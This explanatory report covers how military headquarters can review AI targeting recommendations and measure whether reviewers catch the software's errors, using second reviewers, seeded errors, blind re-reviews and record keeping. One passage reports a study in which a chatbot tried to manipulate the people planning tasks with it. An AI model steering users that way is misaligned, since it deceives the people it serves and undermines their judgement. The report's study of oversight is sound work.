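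A third officer who also misses 80% of the remaining errors would reduce the 24% to about 19%. A check against a new source would reduce it to 12% if the check missed half of the remaining errors. Once two people have studied the same image, a headquarters will usually gain more from new evidence than from a third person studying it.

Second reviewers lose independence when they see the first reviewer's conclusion, work from the same summary or expect the first reviewer to write their performance appraisal. The second reviewer should therefore get the evidence without the first reviewer's conclusion. Talbert also proposes that the person who finds a target should not approve the strike, a separation US forces already practise to some extent. He accepts that this is hard for small units.

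Two reviewers also reject more correct recommendations than one reviewer does. If each independently rejects 10% of correct recommendations, and either can block a strike, together they block 19%. An objection could instead trigger a further check, which would protect against errors while losing fewer real targets.

#### Delphi, IDEA and voting

Groups can pool their views without letting the most senior person decide the answer. In the **Delphi method**, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also begins with private answers, but the group then discusses its evidence and differences. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and a coordinator averages the second estimates.

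Researchers designed both methods to collect experts' own estimates. No published trial seems to have tested either one as a way to review machine recommendations, so their use here is an inference. Both suit a question such as "how likely is it that this building holds weapons?" better than a choice between two detailed plans.

Carro and colleagues provide the nearest recent evidence. When they combined judges' answers by vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the judges who then discussed the question in small groups, individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. These results support IDEA's private answers and averaging more than its discussion. But the discussions lasted ten minutes at most, and all the participants had read the same debate, whereas officers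 who each know something different would have more to gain from discussion.

### Let the reviewer defer, and keep a record

An officer should be able to accept, reject or amend a recommendation, or defer it until someone answers a specific question. If she can only accept or reject it, she has no good way to report that the evidence is insufficient.

People may rarely defer, even when they can. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with AI advice withheld judgement 7% of the time. An unused "defer" button is therefore weak evidence that officers are sure of their answers. The system could defer a case automatically under certain conditions, such as when an image is older than an agreed limit. According to Talbert,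 people will tend to approve a target if it takes five clicks to question it and one to approve it.

He would also have the decision-maker state in one sentence why the target qualifies now. Writing a reason may not improve the decision. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned tasks with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Those who got no warning followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning alone, given at the right moment, cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other two.

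A written reason is still useful to later readers. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A unit that keeps these three records can count how often the machine changed an officer's mind, and in which direction. If it later learns the truth about some targets, or plants known errors in an exercise, it can also check whether the changes were improvements.

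The record should also include the date of every source and the reason for any rejection. Someone must be responsible for correcting the original database, or the software may recommend the same building again. Officers may write less candidly if they expect investigators to read the record, so a unit needs to decide in advance who can see it.

### Match the review to the stakes and the time

Few recommendations need all eight steps. A headquarters could set levels such as these:

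| Recommendation | Time available | Can it be undone? | Review | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order extra spare parts | Days | Mostly | Check data age, record any change | Use the software's figure |
| Send a drone to look at a building | Minutes | Yes | One officer's judgement | Send it if one is free |
| Strike a fixed building | Days or more | No | All eight steps | Do not strike |
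| Strike a mobile launcher | Minutes | No | First judgement, one new source, second officer | Keep tracking it |
| Intercept an incoming missile | Seconds | No | Review the system's settings beforehand | Follow the rule set in advance |

Some arithmetic can help decide if another check is worth the delay. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* the share of errors that the check catches, and *d* the chance that the delay loses a real target. Let *H* be the harm of a wrongful attack, measured in lost targets. If the check itself raises no false alarms, it is worthwhile when

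*p* × *c* × *H* > *d* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 10%, *c* is 60% and a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as losing a real target. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the target is below about 67%. For a building, that chance is usually close to zero. The formula does not replace the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

When time is short, officers should shorten the review rather than rush through the same steps. Checking one new source is probably safer than hurrying through eight checks of the old one. The pathologists in the 2024 experiment agreed with the AI more often under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that about 7% of pathologists' AI-assisted assessments showed clear automation bias. Time pressure did not detectably raise this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

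When a decision takes seconds, most of the review has to happen beforehand. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is much more predictable than a battle. A review before the 2003 Patriot accident could have found that the classification rule was too broad for Iraq. A commander who lets a system act without review of each action should therefore specify where, for how long and against what it may do so.

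### A warehouse flagged as a weapons store

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a weapons store with 82% confidence and recommends a strike, but the only images of the building on file are two years old.

The reviewing officer begins with her unit's list of ways an assessment of a storage site can be wrong. She adds to it that an armed group that once controlled the town has left. She then looks at the images without the software's label and sees a fence, a loading bay and covered lorries. She records a 50% chance that the building held weapons at the time, and notes that she cannot tell what it holds now.

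The recommendation then appears, with the age of the images at the top. The developers had tested the software on images less than three months old, and 85% of its weapons-store flags were correct. She can't infer much about the building today from that figure or the 82%.

She checks the local business register, which the software did not use, and finds that it has listed a food wholesaler at the address since last year. An armed group could be using the business as cover, so the listing doesn't rule out a weapons store. Her alternative explanation is a food depot, and she works out how the two would differ. Shopkeepers' vans would visit a food depot all morning, while a weapons store would probably have guards and fewer visitors.

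Drone footage from two mornings shows about 40 small vans each day. Suppose the analysts think that 60% of food depots would have this much traffic, but only 5% of weapons stores. If a food depot and a weapons store were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a weapons store is now 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for a weapons store to be more likely.

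A second officer gets the images, the register entry and the drone footage, but not the first officer's conclusion. He also thinks the site is a food depot, but notices a locked annexe that no van used. They reject the strike and ask for the annexe to remain under observation. They give a one-sentence reason: "Daily food deliveries, and no evidence of weapons since the old images." The file goes to the office that runs the target database. That office has to confirm that it has changed the entry, so that the correction does not get lost, as one reportedly did at Minab.

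The review takes three days. If the commander had wanted to strike on the first night, the answer should have been no, because the warehouse would still be there when the review ended. A report that missiles were about to leave would make the case more urgent, but the officer would need to check it, and the lorries carrying the missiles might be a better target than the building. The same steps could have supported a strike. If the drone had filmed men unloading rockets, the officers would have had much better grounds for an attack than the software gave them, and could then have estimated the harm to civilians.

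### Does a checklist become a ritual?

Talbert expects people under pressure to find workarounds, and warns that following his rules by rote could weaken the judgement they are meant to protect. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which steps meant to make people think worsened automation bias, and in which physicians grew tired of alerts. Officers who repeatedly type a stock reason such as "meets criteria" will probably stop thinking about the criteria.

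The best way to keep officers from reviewing without thinking is to prefer steps that bring in new evidence over steps that only produce more text. An officer can still ignore a new photograph, but it is harder to review one without thinking than to tick a box. A unit should also remove steps that do no good, but it cannot identify them simply by how often they change a decision. A step that stops a single strike on a school in 500 cases would look useless for months.

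The objection that reviews are slow is partly right. If a full review takes 40 minutes of officers' time, 50 targets a day would need about 33 hours of work, or just over four officers on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with one reviewer could properly review only 12 targets a day. It can add reviewers, reserve the full sequence for the strikes that most need it, or strike fewer targets. If it instead asks one officer to approve all 50, the eight steps will become a formality, however well designed they are.

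## How can an organisation tell whether its review catches errors?

A headquarters usually knows how many recommendations its reviewers approve and override, but these figures do not show whether the review catches errors. Suppose two units each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them, or 2%.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 9 | 2 |
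| Correct ones rejected | 11 | 18 |
| Wrong ones approved | 1 | 98 |

Unit A has an excellent machine and alert reviewers. Unit B has a much worse machine, and its reviewers do no better than if they rejected recommendations at random.

Two other rates distinguish the units. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, which is 90% in Unit A and 2% in Unit B. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject, which is about 1% in Unit A and 2% in Unit B.

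The override rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate. If testing shows that the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override only 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is right.

An organisation can calculate either rate only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, and that is often hard to learn after a strike or after a warning that may have prevented an attack. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The most reliable tests therefore use cases whose answers the organisation already knows.

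### What happens when the queue grows tenfold?

Suppose six reviewers each work eight hours a day. Ten percent of the software's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers reject 10% of the correct ones however busy they are. They catch 70% of the wrong ones when they review 200 recommendations a day, but only 20% when they review 2,000. Both catch rates are assumptions.

| | 200 a day | 2,000 a day |
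|---|---|---|
| Time for each recommendation | 14.4 minutes | 1.44 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones caught | 14 | 40 |
| Wrong ones approved | 6 | 160 |
| Correct ones approved | 162 | 1,620 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 3.6% | 9% |
| Override rate | 16% | 11% |

If the catch rate had not changed, the longer queue would have raised wrong approvals from 6 to 60. Hurried review caused the other 100. At the faster pace, 9% of approvals are wrong, hardly better than the 10% with no review. The override rate also falls, which a commander could easily mistake for a sign that the software has improved.

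### Why people miss rare errors

As a machine improves, its reviewers can miss a larger share of its errors, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. Researchers have studied this mostly in airport security and medical screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among real baggage screeners, though that figure is extreme.

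People may miss rare targets because they become less able to tell a target from a harmless object, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

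A unit that measures both rates can tell these problems apart. In the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct recommendations could start requiring stronger evidence before rejecting anything, and then catch 40% of errors and reject 2% of correct recommendations. Both rates fall, although her ability to distinguish errors from correct recommendations is the same. In the capacity example, only the catch rate fell, so the reviewers had become much worse at making that distinction. Instructions and practice may help reviewers who require too much evidence before rejecting, but those who can no longer recognise errors need more time or better evidence.

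Caruso and colleagues also found that people required even more evidence before reporting that something was there when they learned the right answer after every item. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there, which probably taught people to expect nothing. Feedback seemed to help in the experiments on AI advice, but the machine's errors were much more common there. A unit may therefore do better to give feedback mainly on practice sets with many errors.

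These experiments mostly involve finding an object in a picture. A targeting reviewer also has to notice an old record or a missing document, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that an organisation plants to see whether reviewers catch it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at airports called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

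Planted targets can also help people find real ones. In the team's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Some students also saw 50 planted Ts scattered among the real displays and got feedback after each. Others saw a block of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

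In a later experiment, researchers used two kinds of target and varied how often they planted each. Participants improved most on the kind planted more often. If a targeting unit plants only misidentified vehicles, its officers may therefore get better at catching those but keep missing outdated building records. The planted errors should include the kinds that have caused harm before, such as old labels, wrong addresses and several reports that repeat one source.

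The evidence is mixed on whether planting errors reduces misses, but it is much more clearly useful for measuring them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

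The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a catch rate *c* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a unit needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*².

Estimating a catch rate of 70% to within ten percentage points takes 81 seeded errors, and to within five points takes 323. Separate estimates for six reviewers, each within ten points, take 486. The unit also needs correct recommendations with known answers, about 139 of them to estimate a false-rejection rate of 10% to within five points.

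Planting 81 seeds at two a day would take about six weeks. A unit could finish sooner by planting more each day, but the reviewers would then expect errors and look harder for them. In the letter experiment, the scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A catch rate measured with so many seeds would probably overstate the share of errors the unit catches in its ordinary work. It makes sense to keep the daily number of seeds low when measuring the catch rate and to plant more when training reviewers.

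Seeded errors are safest in exercises. An airport screener who misses a fictitious gun harms nobody, but a false target that gets through a live review could lead to a strike on a real building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to stress-test decision-support software in realistic simulated "military ranges", mainly to expose faults in the software. The same ranges could also test the reviewers under time pressure.

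### Learning from ordinary decisions

Seeded errors show how often reviewers catch errors, but not always why they miss them. Comparing reviewers' first and final judgements can help explain the misses. Suppose reviewers work through 81 seeded errors and record their own answers before they see the machine's. If 57 of their first answers are right but only 33 of their final ones are, seeing the machine's answers has led them to abandon good judgements. If 33 are right in both rounds, deference is probably not the main problem, and the reviewers need better evidence or more skill.

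**Scoring overrides** means finding out which rejections were justified. In the capacity example, 14 of 32 overrides are right at the slower pace and 40 of 220 at the faster one. This score is a poor guide on its own, because an officer who rejects one absurd recommendation a month and approves everything else will have a perfect record. If commanders investigate overrides but never approvals, officers will also learn that approving is safer for their careers.

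In a **blind re-review**, a second team judges a random sample of past cases without seeing the first team's decisions. Suppose the second team reviews 100 approvals, nine of which are wrong, and that it catches 70% of the wrong approvals and mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones. It would object to about six wrong approvals and nine correct ones. More than half of its objections would be mistaken, so somebody would have to check each objection against new evidence.

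A unit should repeat its tests after every model update. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but its remaining errors are harder to spot and the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. Of 200 recommendations, ten are now wrong and reviewers approve six of those, as many as before. The unit might not notice this drop in the catch rate if it tests with old seeds, because they contain mistakes that the new model no longer makes. It can run past cases through both versions and build new seeds from the errors that only the new version makes.

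### Follow up the rejections too

Organisations have more reason to investigate the recommendations they acted on than the ones they rejected. In the 200-a-day example, a unit that later learned the truth about all 168 approved recommendations would find that 162 were correct. It might conclude that the software is right 96% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The approved recommendations are more accurate because the reviewers had already removed most of the software's errors.

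Checking a random sample of rejections corrects this. Suppose the unit investigates half of the 32 rejected recommendations and finds that seven of those 16 were wrong. It can then estimate that 14 of the 32 were wrong. Adding the six wrong recommendations that reviewers approved gives about 20 errors, of which reviewers caught 14, or 70%. One day's sample is far too small to rely on, but a few months of samples would be useful. A building that reviewers rejected as a target may also be easier to investigate than one that a missile has destroyed.

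The same bias can distort a hybrid forecast. If an agency learned only from approved cases, it would find that events the software gave a 90% chance happened 96% of the time. It would then raise the software's forecasts and probably give them too much weight.

The agency can improve those weights by keeping complete review records. For each question, it needs the machine's probability, the analyst's first and final estimates, the outcome and the model version. The first estimate matters most because the final one already reflects the machine's forecast.

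The record should also include what the commander did, since that action could have prevented the forecast event. Excluding warnings that led to action would create another bias, because commanders tend to act on the strongest warnings. Analysts can avoid some of the problem by also forecasting earlier signs, such as whether enemy units leave their barracks within a week, which the commander's response is less likely to change.

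### What do outside testers and investigators publish?

A headquarters that assesses its own reviewers has an interest in the result. In the United States, the main independent check on new weapons is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that the tested system differed from the one troops received. A review test becomes outdated in a similar way when the model changes.

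The annual report has no chapter on the Maven Smart System, and the list of 173 systems under DOT&E's oversight has no entry by that name. DOT&E wants to measure operators' workload and fatigue, and it considers surveys often the only way to do so. Surveys can show that officers feel rushed, but measuring the share of errors they catch requires cases with known answers.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats tests of human–machine teaming and "calibrated trust" as critical during development. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also accepts that dedicated operational tests alone are not enough for systems as complex as AI, and favours using data from a system's whole life. For a review team, that would mean planting errors regularly, including after the software enters service.

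DOT&E now has far fewer people for this work. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 after a reorganisation in May 2025, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that some remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 programmes came off the oversight list, although DOT&E says it merged some entries. In February 2026 the list covered only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

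The public can also see less of DOT&E's work. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and viewing its current oversight list now requires a government access card. The watchdog group POGO, which has archived the reports, argues that the removal appears to break federal law. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

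Some secrecy about reviews is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that officers missed 60% of a certain kind of decoy would build more of that kind. But there is little security reason to keep the results from auditors with clearances, and an enemy would learn very little from a yearly catch rate averaged over many units.

Civilian-harm investigators could give testers the information they lack about what happened in past strikes, but the investigators have also lost capacity. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) records that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a civilian-harm database that was on track to open that October, and warned that the Pentagon might not comply with a policy required by law. The under secretary responsible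 partially agreed with the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance.

Only part of what the centre still learns is public. It circulated its study of the 2025 US campaign in Yemen as a classified report. It also tested an AI assistant that cut by 97% the time staff needed to validate information about civilians, but its annual report gives no accuracy figure.

Another study for the centre suggested that large wars may require estimating overall harm instead of investigating each incident. That may be the only practical way to track harm across thousands of strikes. But a unit cannot learn from an overall estimate which of its approvals were wrong, so it would still need to investigate a random sample of strikes.
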